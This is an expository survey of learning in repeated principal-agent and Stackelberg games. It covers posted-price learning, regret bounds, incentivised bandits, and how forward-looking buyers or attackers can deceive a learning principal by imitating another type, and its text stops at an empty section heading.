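# Myopic, Forward-Looking and Adversarial Agents: What a Learning Principal Can Guarantee

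## Principals, agents and incentives that respond to past behaviour

Suppose a seller meets the same buyer every day and does not know the most he would pay. Each day she names a price, he buys or walks away, and she can use his decision to set the next day's price. The seller is an example of what economists call a principal, the party who sets the incentives, and the buyer is an example of an agent, the party who responds to them. Game theorists study how much she can earn over many days, and how that amount changes if he knows she is learning from him.

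One real example is online advertising, where web publishers sell space through ad exchanges that run an automated auction each time someone opens a page. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) points out that many of these auctions attract only one bidder. With no rival to push the price up, the publisher's reserve price, the lowest she will accept, is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may want thousands of these slots a day, so she has many chances to learn about him.

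Other relationships have the same shape. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, mention a defender who spreads guards over several targets before an attacker picks one, and a tax authority that sets its audit rules before anyone files a return. In an example that Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, adapt from earlier work, a drug company designs a clinical trial and a regulator decides, on seeing the outcome, whether to approve the drug. The company is the principal there, although the regulator has the legal authority, because she moves first and shapes what he will respond to. (Names vary a good deal in this literature. Leader and follower, seller and buyer, or regulator and firm often mean principal and agent.)

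### A single round

The buyer's valuation is his type, the private information that determines how he responds. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 80 cents to him. At a price of 60 cents, he gains 20 cents by buying and nothing by declining, so buying is his best response, the action that gains him the most in the current round. At 90 cents, his best response is to decline. A seller who knew his type would charge 80 cents.

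At exactly 80, he has no reason to prefer buying. Theorists by convention assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour, and a small change in the offer is usually enough to remove the tie. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which a worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs him 1, or work hard, which costs him 2. With either level of effort, the principal receives 7 if the result is good and 1 if it is bad. The result is good half the time under moderate effort and five times in six under hard work. She sees only the result, not his effort, and pays him 3 for a good one. He then nets 0.5 on average from either level of effort (half of 3, less 1; or five sixths of 3, less 2), while she nets 2.5 if he makes a moderate effort and 3.5 if he works hard. A bonus slightly above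 3 would make him prefer hard work. Real agents may also miss the best response by a little. A choice is called an ε-approximate best response if it gives up at most a small amount ε of the agent's payoff in the current round.

All of this assumes that the principal can commit, meaning that she moves first and then stands by her move. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows how much she can gain from commitment, using a game in which each player has two actions. The principal's payoff comes first in each cell.

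| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Principal plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, Up is better for the principal whatever the agent does, because she gets 1 instead of 0 if he plays Left and 3 instead of 2 if he plays Right. He can work this out, so he plays Left, and each of them gets 1. If she instead commits to Down before he moves, his best response is Right, and she gets 2. This works only if the commitment binds her and he can see it. If she merely announced Down, she could gain 1 by switching back to Up whatever he did, so he would expect the switch and play Left.

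She can do better still by committing to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right then gives the agent 0.51 on average and Left gives him 0.49, so he plays Right, and she earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the two probabilities approach 0.5, her average payoff approaches 2.5. The agent must see the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Security agencies rely on the same condition when they randomise their patrols, since an attacker may learn how often guards visit each target without learning where they will be today.

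That figure of 2.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the principal can earn per round by committing to an action (or to odds over actions) when she knows the agent's payoffs and he best-responds. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a two-player game the player who commits does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves. They also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

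To find the right commitment, however, the principal has to know the agent's payoffs. The table gives these payoffs, but the seller in the ad exchange doesn't know them, and if she plays only once she can do little more than guess.

### The same game, many times

The principal can learn about the agent by dealing with him repeatedly. She offers terms, records what he does, and then offers new terms. Her learning policy is the rule she uses to choose each new offer from her past observations. For example, she might lower the price by a tenth after every refusal and otherwise leave it unchanged.

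Most of the models let her commit to this rule as well. In the setting of Amin and colleagues, the seller announces her pricing algorithm before the first sale, and the buyer then chooses his best strategy against it. This requires more of both parties than a commitment to today's price, because she must bind herself for the whole relationship and he must believe her. Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*, observe that advertisers often do not trust an exchange to run the mechanism it announces.

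Once the principal learns from the agent's behaviour, each of his choices is also evidence about him. Suppose he declines a price of 70 cents. If he best-responds every day, she can conclude that the slot is worth no more than 70 to him. But a buyer who values it at 80 might also decline, giving up 10 cents today in the hope of paying 50 tomorrow, and she cannot tell the two apart. Departing from the best response in order to change what the principal offers later is called manipulation. An engineer tuning a controller for an unfamiliar machine also has to balance experimenting against using what she already knows, but the machine's responses are not chosen to influence her. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) draw this contrast in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, and argue that the trade-off changes fundamentally when the learner is learning about a strategic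 agent.

Whether the refusal is worth 10 cents to him depends on how much he cares about tomorrow. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to the next round relative to this one. A payoff two rounds away gets weight $\gamma^2$, one three rounds away $\gamma^3$, and so on. If $x_t$ is the principal's action in round $t$, $y_t$ is the agent's, and $v$ is the agent's payoff, then over $T$ rounds he values the whole sequence at

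$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, v(x_t, y_t).$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9, a gain of 10 cents tomorrow counts as 9 cents today. However long the game lasts, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1−$\gamma$). This limit, called the discounted horizon, is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. It is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent may discount because he doubts that he will still be around, or because he prefers to have things now. Amin and colleagues give the example of a film distributor, for whom an advertisement shown long after the release is almost worthless. The principal in these models usually gives equal weight to her earnings in every round, on the view that sellers can wait for revenue more easily than buyers can wait for goods.

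Her own performance needs a yardstick, and the natural one is what she could have earned had she known his type from the start. Regret is her total shortfall from such a benchmark. Write $V$ for the Stackelberg value and $u$ for the principal's payoff. Then, following Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\,V - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

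For the buyer with a fixed valuation of 80 cents, $V$ is 80. Each sale at 65 adds 15 to the seller's regret, and each refusal adds 80. If the buyer's valuation varies from day to day, the benchmark becomes the average revenue from the best single price. Regret depends on the choice of benchmark, and two variants have their own names. Strategic regret compares the seller's revenue with what she would have earned from an agent who best-responded every round, as in the formula above. Policy regret takes into account how the agent would have behaved had she followed another policy.

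The principal can't expect zero regret, because she starts out ignorant and some of her early prices will be wrong. She can hope for sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so her average loss per round approaches zero. Suppose her regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$. After 100 rounds she has lost 10 in total, or 0.1 a round. After 10,000 rounds she has lost 100, or 0.01 a round, and after a million rounds the average is 0.001. In the long run she earns nearly as much per round as a fully informed principal would. With linear regret, she would keep losing, say, 0.1 a round forever. This is why theorists count sublinear regret as success, though a modest one. The long run may take more rounds than the relationship will last, so the exact rate of growth matters too.

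### Kinds of agent

Everything so far leaves open how the agent decides. Four assumptions recur.

| Agent | What he maximises | What he knows about the learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | His payoff in the current round | Irrelevant; he would ignore it even if he knew it |
| Forward-looking | His own discounted payoff over all rounds | He knows it in full and expects the principal to keep to it |
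| No-regret | His own total payoff, which comes on average close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight | He need not know it; he learns from the results of his actions |
| Adversarial | Unspecified; any behaviour is possible | Possibly everything |

The boundaries are less sharp than the table makes them look. A discount factor of 0 turns a forward-looking agent into a myopic one. Agrawal and colleagues also fill in the space between, with a buyer who counts the current round and the next $k$ rounds and ignores the rest. They are frank about how much full foresight demands: the buyer has to understand the seller's mechanism completely, believe that the relationship will continue, and believe that she will not change the rules. Their no-regret buyer makes none of these assumptions. He disregards her description of the mechanism and runs a learning algorithm on what he has observed.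 The standard definition of such an algorithm, which Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, also use, requires only that no single action, played throughout, would have done significantly better. (The regret here is the agent's. The principal's regret is a separate quantity with a different benchmark.)

Both forward-looking and adversarial agents may spoil the principal's learning, but a forward-looking agent pursues his own payoff and need not want to harm her. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*. In their model, a government subsidises travellers to take public transport and infers from each traveller's past trips how large a subsidy he needs. To get more money, a traveller may drive more often than he would like so that he seems hard to persuade,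 wasting public funds as a side effect.

The game that Güçlü and colleagues study shows how specific the agent's aim can be. The principal and agent each put effort towards a target whose size only the agent knows. Both lose if their joint effort overshoots or falls short, and each dislikes making an effort, so the agent would like the principal to do all the work. For one simple choice of the constants in the game's formulas, she will do so if she believes the target is five times its true size. Pushing her estimate further than that, to ten times the true size, would leave both of them worse off, because she would overshoot.

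Conitzer's table illustrates the same point with smaller numbers. If the principal commits to Down, a best-responding agent plays Right and she gets 2. An agent who wished her ill could play Left and reduce her to 0, but he would give up a payoff of 1 to do it. If she has to allow for that, her safest action is Up, which guarantees her at least 1, whereas Down guarantees her 0 and even odds between the two guarantee 0.5. But if the agent is merely self-interested, preparing for an enemy could leave her with 1 instead of the 2.5 she could have had. The two kinds of agent behave alike only in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

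Zhang and colleagues note that in the dominant approach to learning in games, each player prepares for an arbitrary, possibly hostile, sequence of payoffs. They add that this may not be best when the opponents are learners with goals of their own. But a guarantee that assumes nothing about the agent holds even if the principal misjudges him.

For each kind of agent, the question is whether a principal who does not initially know the agent's type can guarantee that her average earnings approach the Stackelberg value, and how many rounds that takes.

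## Myopic agents and what can be learned from them

A myopic agent has no reason to hide how much he values the good. Each time the seller names a price, the agent's decision to buy or not unintentionally reveals whether the good is worth that much to him.

### Finding a price

Suppose the buyer's valuation is $0.80, but the seller knows only that it lies between $0 and $1. She can search by bisection, always setting the price at the midpoint of the range that is still possible.

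| Round | Price | Buyer's choice | Range still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Buys | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Buys | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Declines | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | Declines | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.78125 | Buys | 0.78125 to 0.8125 |

The range halves every round. After five rounds she can stop searching and always charge 0.78125, the highest price he has accepted. He will always buy, and she will earn just under 2 cents less per round than a seller who knew his valuation.

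But over a million rounds, those 2 cents add up to 18,750 dollars, so more questions are worthwhile in a longer relationship. Twenty rounds of bisection shrink the range to less than a millionth of a dollar. In general, she needs about $\log_2 T$ questions for $T$ rounds. This buyer would refuse ten of the twenty prices, costing her 80 cents each time, and her regret over the million rounds would be about 9 dollars.

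She can do better by approaching his value from below, because a refusal costs her far more than a price slightly too low. If the remaining range has width $w$, she starts at the bottom and raises the price in steps of $w^2$ until he refuses. She makes at most $1/w$ sales on the way up and loses at most $w$ on each, so these sales cost her at most 1 dollar in total. The refusal costs at most another dollar and leaves a range of width $w^2$. The widths run 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on. Against the same buyer, her regret over a million rounds falls to about 4.50 dollars.

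Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton analysed this problem in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits the paper with founding the study of learning from posted prices. Their regret bound for a fixed valuation is of order $\log \log T$. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes this bound as tight, meaning no policy can improve on that rate.

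They also considered buyers whose valuations are drawn at random from a distribution the seller doesn't know. Learning is then far slower, because the seller learns about only one buyer from each refusal and has to try the same price many times to find out how often it sells. According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), they proved that no policy can make regret grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. They also found a policy whose regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{T \log T}$ under some assumptions about demand.

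### Finding a commitment

A seller chooses a single price, but a security agency has to choose the probability of guarding each of many targets. In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) point out that an algorithm for computing the best commitment depends on an accurate description of the game, so an agency that has the attackers' payoffs wrong will also get its patrols wrong. The agency can instead learn those payoffs from what attackers do.

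In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the agent plays Right as long as the principal plays Up no more than half the time. If she didn't know his payoffs, she could again use bisection to find that switching point, trying different probabilities of Up and watching what he does.

With three actions, her possible commitments form a triangle, with one pure action at each corner. The agent's best responses divide the triangle into regions with straight borders, one region for each action he might take. Once she knows the borders, she can compute the best commitment within each region by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and then pick the best of these. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009), showed how to find the borders:

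1. Try commitments at random until every sufficiently large region has turned up at least once.
2. For each of the agent's actions, keep a set of commitments that might belong to its region. At the start, this is the whole triangle.
3. Where two of these sets overlap, try a commitment in the overlap and see what the agent does. Then bisect along the line from there to a known point in a different region, until a border appears.
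4. Find enough other points on that border to fix its position, again by bisection, and shrink the sets accordingly. Repeat until none overlap.

If the principal has $d$ actions and the agent $k$, this takes on the order of

$$F k \log k + d k^2 L$$

rounds, where $L$ is the number of binary digits of precision and $F$ is 1 divided by the share of the space that the smallest relevant region occupies. With three actions each, 20 digits and a smallest region covering a tenth of the triangle, the formula gives fewer than 600 rounds. If that region covers only a millionth, it gives more than 3 million, nearly all of them spent on random search.

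*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia, 2014) removed this weakness for security games with an algorithm whose number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. For $n$ targets, the bound was of order $n^{6.5}L$. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) reduced it to $n^3L$, which is about 3,000 times smaller for ten targets, ignoring constants.

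All of these methods assume one fixed set of payoffs to discover. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) allows different types of attacker to arrive in any order and still obtains sublinear regret against the best fixed commitment, provided each attacker best-responds to the patrol he faces.

### Paying the agent to choose

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to decide how often to try each of several slot machines with unknown odds. In an incentivised bandit, an agent chooses among $K$ options, and his choice gives both him and the principal a reward. The principal can influence him only by attaching a payment to an option. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the examples of an electricity utility that pays a company to hold battery capacity in reserve and a healthcare provider that pays patients to keep taking their medicine.

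Here is a small case with three options.

| Option | His reward | Her reward | Payment needed | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Left alone, he picks A. To move him to another option, she has to make up the difference between that option and his favourite. If $s_a$ is his reward from option $a$, the smallest sufficient payment is

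$$\pi_a^* = \max_b s_b - s_a,$$

plus a sliver to break the tie. She does best to pay for B. This is also the option with the largest combined reward, and that is no coincidence. Her net gain is always the combined reward minus a constant, the agent's reward from his favourite.

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent who knows his own rewards and each round takes whatever pays him most. The principal knows neither his rewards nor her own average rewards. She first uses bisection to find the payment each option requires. For B, she might offer 0.5 (he takes it), 0.25 (he goes back to A), 0.375 (he takes it), and so on for $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ rounds. She then adds $1/T$ so that he is never indifferent. The result exceeds the smallest sufficient payment by at most $2/T$, so she overpays by no more than 2 over the entire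 game. From then on she has an ordinary bandit problem, in which each option is worth her reward minus the payment.

Her regret is of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. For three options and a million rounds, the bisection takes 60 rounds, while the bandit term is about 6,400 before constants. So learning about a truthful agent adds little to her regret. Nearly all of it comes from the noise in her own rewards, which she would face even if she could choose the options herself. Scheid and colleagues also treat options that change from round to round and are described by $d$ numerical features, for which the bound is $d\sqrt{T}\log T$.

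### An agent who is still learning his own rewards

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an agent who is as greedy as before but, like a shopper faced with unfamiliar products, has to estimate how much he will like each option. He picks the option for which his average reward so far plus any payment is highest.

Plain bisection can now fail even though the agent isn't hiding anything. Suppose he has tried A four times with an average reward of 0.5, and his average for B is 0.3. A payment just above 0.2 would move him to B. The principal has already seen 0.25 succeed, so she tries 0.125. He chooses A, happens to receive a reward of 1, and his average for A rises to 0.6. She now needs to pay more than 0.3, but she has ruled out everything above 0.25.

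Liu and Ratliff deal with this by having the principal check. Whenever a payment fails, she immediately offers the last one that worked. If that fails too, she ends the search, because the answer has moved out of range. She then pays a margin on top of her estimate to cover later swings in the agent's averages. She also occasionally pays him to try options she has already judged to be bad, because the payment she needs depends on his current favourite. If he has tried that option only a few times, his average for it is unstable, and so is the payment.

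With these changes, her regret is of order $\sqrt{KT \log(KT)}$, almost the same as with an agent who knows his rewards. It gets worse if he also experiments at random. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options, the bounds compare as follows.

| Agent's behaviour | Source of the bound | Regret grows like | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows his rewards and always takes the best offer | Scheid and colleagues | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
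| Takes the truly best offer, with ever rarer exceptions | Dogan and colleagues | $T^{11/12}$ | 316,000 |
| The same | Liu and Ratliff | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Takes the best offer by his own estimates | Liu and Ratliff | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| The same, with ever rarer random experiments | Liu and Ratliff | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

The bound of Dogan and colleagues is barely sublinear. The game would have to last a trillion times longer for the bound on the average loss per round to fall by a factor of ten. Their analysis also identifies a limit on any such principal, who can't reliably learn the agent's tastes until he has mostly learned them himself. It isn't known whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible for an agent who both estimates and experiments, since the proven lower bound is only $\sqrt{KT}$.

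Two papers by Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the approach to many agents who each choose an amount, such as how much electricity to use, while a planner sets taxes or subsidies. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* assumes that each agent's cost depends only on his own action. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* allows the agents to affect one another, and assumes that in every round they settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing only his own choice. The planner alternates between random incentives that test the agents' preferences and the incentives that look best on her current estimates. She goes back to testing whenever her accumulated information falls below a threshold that rises over time. She learns nothing from some responses, such as when a household that has already cut its consumption to the minimum doesn't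 react to a higher tax.

The principal's regret in the later paper grows like $\sqrt{t}\log t$ after $t$ rounds, but this is a sum of squared shortfalls, and squaring makes small shortfalls smaller. The result guarantees only about $t^{3/4}$ for ordinary regret, so the $\sqrt{t}\log t$ rate isn't directly comparable with the bandit results.

### Why assume myopia?

Everything above depends on the agent's treating each round as if it were the last. Theorists defend that assumption in several ways.

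The simplest defence of assuming a myopic agent is that he may be there for only one round. Kleinberg and Leighton have a different buyer arrive each time, and Letchford and colleagues imagine a new agent in every round so that he cannot mislead the principal. A tourist buying a souvenir has nothing to gain from making it cheaper for the next tourist. But many agents do come back, as Amin and colleagues observed of advertisers and Haghtalab and colleagues of long-lived agents generally. The $\log \log T$ regret rate for pricing also requires every buyer to have the same valuation. That is natural for one returning buyer, though he would have to ignore how his answers affect later prices, and it is odd for a stream of strangers. If the strangers' valuations vary at random, they still answer honestly, but the seller's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

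The same buyers may return but be so numerous that none can noticeably move the price. How far this holds depends on the learning policy as well as the number of buyers. Suppose a seller sets the price that would have earned the most from her last 100 bids, 50 of them at 1 dollar and 50 at 49 cents. Charging 1 dollar would have earned 50 dollars and charging 49 cents would have earned 49, so she charges 1 dollar. If two of the high bidders had bid 49 cents instead, the higher price would have earned only 48 dollars, and she would have cut the price to 49 cents. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* measures how far a given number of buyers can lower the price learned by this kind of policy when all valuations are drawn at random from one distribution. Random samples will often be less sensitive to a few bids than my example. But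 a large population gives no protection if the principal sets separate terms for each agent, because each agent is then the only source of data about himself.

Planning also takes effort and knowledge. Dogan and colleagues concede that their agent could pretend to have different rewards to extract larger payments, and that the principal could not stop him. They reply that he could exploit this fully only if he also knew her rewards, and that agents in most of their applications are not so sophisticated. Only evidence on how people and firms behave can settle the second claim, and an agent can profit from misleading the principal without doing so perfectly. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, by Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, shows that an agent with the means to calculate can work out which false payoffs to imitate when the principal queries his best responses. The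 regret bound of Dogan and colleagues does not cover such an agent, because its proof requires his choices to match his true rewards in all but a shrinking share of rounds.

The last defence of assuming a myopic agent is convenience. The assumption reduces the principal's problem to search and statistics, and the resulting rates give a standard for judging what happens with more difficult agents. Vasileiou and colleagues call the immediate best response a standard idealisation. However, the methods that learn fastest from honest answers also rely most heavily on each answer. Bisection discards half of the remaining range after a single choice and never revisits it. If the buyer with a valuation of 0.80 declines the second price, 0.75, he gives up 5 cents once, and the seller never again asks him for as much as 75 cents.

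## How a forward-looking agent manipulates a learning principal

The buyer gains far more by lying from the first round than by refusing 0.75. The simplest way is to answer every question as a buyer with a lower valuation would. Suppose he still values the good at 0.80 but always acts as if he valued it at 0.30. The seller again asks five questions by bisection and then keeps charging the highest price the buyer has accepted.

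| Round | Honest answers | His gain | Answers of a 0.30 buyer | His gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys at 0.5 | 0.30 | Declines 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | Buys at 0.75 | 0.05 | Buys at 0.25 | 0.55 | +0.50 |
| 3 | Declines 0.875 | 0 | Declines 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Declines 0.8125 | 0 | Declines 0.3125 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and every later round | Buys at 0.78125 | 0.01875 | Buys at 0.28125 | 0.51875 | +0.50 |

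The buyer is 30 cents down after the first round and 20 cents up after the second. From the fifth round on, he is 50 cents better off in each round. Only a buyer who gave each round less than about half the weight of the one before would lose by this strategy.

The seller notices nothing odd. She has concluded that the buyer's valuation lies between 0.28125 and 0.3125, so she thinks she is losing at most 3 cents a round, but she is losing 52. Over a million rounds her regret is about 519,000 dollars, compared with about 19,000 when he answered honestly. More questions would not help her, since twenty rounds of bisection would only give her a more precise estimate of the false valuation, to within a millionth of a dollar.

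*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) calls a pricing policy consistent if it never offers a price below one the buyer has accepted or above one he has refused. Bisection and Kleinberg and Leighton's faster search are both consistent, so a buyer can mislead them in the same way. If this buyer refused 0.5 under bisection and then answered honestly, he would end up paying only 0.46875. That is why *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* describes bisection as "too aggressive" for a buyer who may lie. In a long relationship, this buyer would do best to act as if the good were worth 0.05 to him, refuse the first four prices, and pay about 3 cents from then on.

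### What counts as manipulation

Güçlü and colleagues measure manipulation as the distance between what the agent does and his best response to the terms in front of him:

$$y_t = \mathrm{BR}(x_t) + m_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the principal's offer, $y_t$ is his action, and $m_t$ is the manipulation. In their game of joint effort towards a target, with the same simple constants as before, his cost in each round works out as

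$$2m_t^2 + 0.02\,(z_t - 5\zeta)^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is the true size of the target and $z_t$ is her current estimate of it. When he acts, her estimate for that round is already fixed, so if there were no later rounds he would choose $m_t = 0$. His only reason to choose anything else is to push her later estimates towards $5\zeta$, the value that suits him best.

A worker who slacks because nobody can see him is best-responding, and he would do the same on his last day, so he is not manipulating anyone in this sense. The buyer's refusals are almost the reverse. He gives something up at the time by refusing, and the seller sees the refusal but not the reason for it.

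Manipulation also differs from a single false report. If the seller asked a buyer for his valuation just once, the buyer could say "30 cents" without giving anything up. The buyer in the table has to turn down prices of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, forgoing gains of 30, 42.5 and 48.75 cents.

Manipulation also differs from a threat because it leaves the seller mistaken about the buyer's interest. A threat works only if she believes he will act against his interest. He could announce that he will never pay more than 30 cents, but a seller who knew that the good was worth 80 cents to him could offer it at 60 and wait.

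### Imitating another type

The buyer's lie is convincing because an honest buyer with a valuation of 0.30 would have given the same answers. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this strategy in general. The agent picks another type and answers every query as that type would, so the principal finds the best commitment against that type instead of the agent's real one. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) remarks that the principal will often find this deception almost impossible to detect, because the agent's behaviour contains no contradictions.

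Birmpas and colleagues use a small game to show how much a forward-looking agent can gain. The version below fills in numbers and lists the principal's payoff first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal plays Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Principal plays Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The principal gets 1 if she plays Up and the agent plays Left, and nothing otherwise. Right gives the agent 0.1 whatever she plays, while Left gives him 1 if she plays Down and nothing if she plays Up. If he is honest, he plays Left as long as she plays Up no more than 90% of the time. So she plays Up 90% of the time and averages 0.9, while he averages 0.1.

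Now suppose he behaves as if Right were worth 0.99 to him. He then plays Left only if she plays Up no more than 1% of the time. A principal who searches for his switching point will find it at 1% and commit to that. She averages 0.01, and he gets 0.99. (He stops short of pretending that Right is worth 1, because she would then earn nothing from any commitment and might not choose the one he wants.)

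There is a limit to what he can make her do. Let $M$ be her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever he plays:

$$M = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\, u(x,y).$$

Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can bring about an outcome by imitation if and only if it gives the principal at least her maximin value $M$. The condition is necessary because if she expected less than $M$, she would switch to her maximin strategy, whatever the agent's preferences seemed to be. It is sufficient because the agent can give the reply he wants when she makes the commitment he wants, and answer her other commitments in ways that are bad for her.

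Checking whether his answers fit some payoff table does not limit what he can achieve. The check could catch arbitrary answers, because a real agent's best-response regions have straight borders and arbitrary answers may not produce them. But the proof shows that he can achieve the same outcomes with answers that do fit some payoff table. He can also find the best such outcome quickly. For each of his own actions, he uses linear programming to find the commitment that would give him the highest true payoff while leaving her at least $M$. He then picks the best of these and constructs false payoffs to match. If several commitments would look equally good to her, he can usually make her prefer the one he wants by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff.

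In the game above, the principal's maximin payoff $M$ is 0, so she has no protection. In Conitzer's game, $M$ is 1. If the agent in that game plays Right only when she is almost certain to play Down, she gets about 2 instead of 2.5, and he gets about 1 instead of 0.5. A seller's maximin payoff is 0 because a buyer can always refuse, which is why the price in the first example could fall almost to zero.

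These results ignore what the agent loses by lying while the principal is still learning, because they assume that learning is short and the relationship long. That assumption suits the buyer. Once the price has settled at 28 cents, he gives up nothing by keeping up the act, because he values the item at 80 cents and is happy to buy it. In the joint-effort game, the agent may have to keep making an extra effort to maintain the lie. With the constants above, making his target look one unit larger takes half a unit of extra effort in every round. Suppose his true target is 1 and the principal keeps updating her estimate to match what she sees. Imitating an agent with a target of 2 would then cost him 0.5 a round and save him only 0.14. His best lie is a target of about 1.15, which lowers his cost from 0.32 to 0.31, so this principal loses something but is not badly fooled.

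### Attackers who pose as enemies

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applies imitation to security games. In its example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if he meets the guard. Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, which makes the targets equally attractive to him. He attacks A and gains 0.75 on average, while she loses 0.25.

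If the agent acts during the principal's learning phase as though A were worth only 1 to him, she concludes that he values the two targets equally and splits the guard's time between them. He then attacks A, and both his average gain and her average loss double, to 1.5 and 0.5 respectively.

By lying in this way, the attacker makes the game look zero-sum, as if he only wanted to hurt the defender. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games, an attacker who can imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to play her maximin strategy. She could have worked out that strategy from her own payoffs before the first attack, so she has learned nothing useful.

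Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved the same theorem in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* and explained the intuition. The attacker wants as little protection as possible on the target he means to hit. But if an attack there would hurt the defender more than an attack on the other targets she guards, she will move guards towards it. The least protection he can hope for is therefore the level at which her losses are equal across the targets she guards, which is the level her maximin strategy provides.

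In the example with three targets, the attacker only wants to hit an unguarded target, and the third target matters little to the defender. If he were honest, she would protect all three equally, he would attack the third, and each would get 1/3 on average. By posing as an enemy, he gets her to leave the third target unguarded. He then gains 1 and she gets 0, which is less than she would get if he were honest but more than her maximin payoff of −1/3.

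The theorem doesn't extend to other games, as Nguyen and Xu show with a couple choosing between opera and basketball. Both want to go together, but she prefers opera (2 for her, 1 for him) and he prefers basketball (1 for her, 2 for him). If they go to different events, both get 0. She moves first. If he is honest, she picks opera and he gets 1. Posing as her enemy would get him 4/3 on average. Pretending that he will go to basketball whatever she does gets him 2, because she then joins him. This pretence has the same effect as a commitment and removes her advantage from moving first.

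Simulations differ on how much a defender loses to manipulation in a typical game. When Gan and colleagues drew the possible attacker types at random, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little, but she lost a great deal once they added a zero-sum type. Nguyen and Xu found significant losses even when the attacker could misstate his payoffs only within narrow intervals. One likely reason for the difference is that their attacker could adjust his payoffs target by target, while Gan and colleagues' attacker had to copy one of the listed types in full. A defender who can rule out most types in advance stands to lose less.

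The defender can also discourage deception by changing how she responds to what she learns. Suppose that whenever she concludes that an even split is best, she guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker posing as someone who values the targets equally must then attack B to stay in character, which gains him only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. Gan and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that, given a finite list of attacker types, finds the defender's best policy of this kind, under which no type gains by posing as another. The algorithm runs quickly for security games, but they show that the same problem is NP-hard in Stackelberg games generally. They also assume that the attacker never breaks character, arguing that doing so would give him away.

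### When the principal tracks only her own earnings

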